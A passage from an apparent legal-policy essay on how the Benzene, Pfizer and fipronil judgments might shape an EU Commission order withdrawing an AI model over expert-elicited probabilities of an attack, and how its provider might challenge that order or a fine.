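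The lead opinion, by Justice Stevens for four of the nine justices, held that OSHA first had to find a "significant risk" at the existing limit. It said a one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, while a one in a thousand chance that regularly breathing petrol vapour would be fatal might well be. OSHA did not have to calculate an exact probability, and could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientific opinion supported them. In 1987 OSHA reissued the limit of 1 part per million, this time with a quantitative estimate of the risk.

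The Benzene examples concern the risk to one person, so they are a poor guide to catastrophes. A 0.5% yearly chance of an attack that kills a thousand people is an expected five deaths a year, or a risk of about one in 90 million for each of the EU's 450 million people. That is far closer to the glass of water than to the petrol vapour, yet few governments would ignore such a threat. A court that applied the examples to AI would have to decide whether "significant" refers to each person's risk or to the whole event.

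### An order against a model, and the provider's defence

No court has yet applied these decisions to an elicited probability under the AI Act, so what follows is an inference from cases about chemicals and antibiotics. The Benzene decision interprets one US statute and would not bind an EU court.

Suppose the Commission orders the provider to withdraw its model because an independent panel put the yearly probability of an attack at 5%. If the panel gave only the number, the provider could call it conjecture, and *Pfizer* would support that argument. The order would be much easier to defend if the Commission's own tests had shown that the model helps beginners in the laboratory and the experts had explained how they got from those results to 5%. The elicited probability would then be one part of a scientific assessment. *Pfizer* did not require the Council to calculate a probability, so the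 Commission might also defend the order without one.

The fipronil judgment suggests that the Commission would also have to consider what users would lose if the model were withdrawn, and whether stricter safeguards would be enough. A probability helps the Commission compare the harm that each measure would prevent. If a panel estimated only the total risk, and not how much safeguards would reduce it, the Commission's choice of measure would be open to legal challenge.

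The provider might challenge the order by citing its own panel's 0.5%, but this would probably not be enough. EU judges reviewing for manifest error do not usually choose between two credible scientific opinions, and a company has to produce evidence that makes the authority's assessment implausible. If both sides have competent panels, their disagreement shows that the risk is uncertain, and the precautionary principle allows the Commission to act under uncertainty. An elicited probability is therefore likely to be more useful to a regulator defending an order than to a provider challenging one.

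The provider would do better to challenge the evidence behind the 5%. It could show that the Commission's experts had misunderstood the question, had assumed that the model had no safeguards, or had never seen a laboratory trial in which the model gave beginners no help. To do so, it would need the panel's questions, reasons and evidence. A regulator that expects providers to document their panels should therefore document its own equally well.

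Slow court proceedings also favour the regulator. Pfizer asked the court to suspend the ban during the case, but the court's president refused in 1999, and the judgment came almost four years after the ban. An AI model would be obsolete by then, so the decision on whether to suspend the order would in practice settle the matter. A judge would make that decision quickly, with little chance to examine how either panel had worked.

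The provider's estimate could be more useful in a dispute over a fine, which the EU courts can cancel or reduce. Article 101 requires the Commission to show that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. A provider that had consulted independent experts, tested their calibration and reported that one of them answered 5% would have good evidence that it had taken care, even if its 0.5% estimate later proved far too low.
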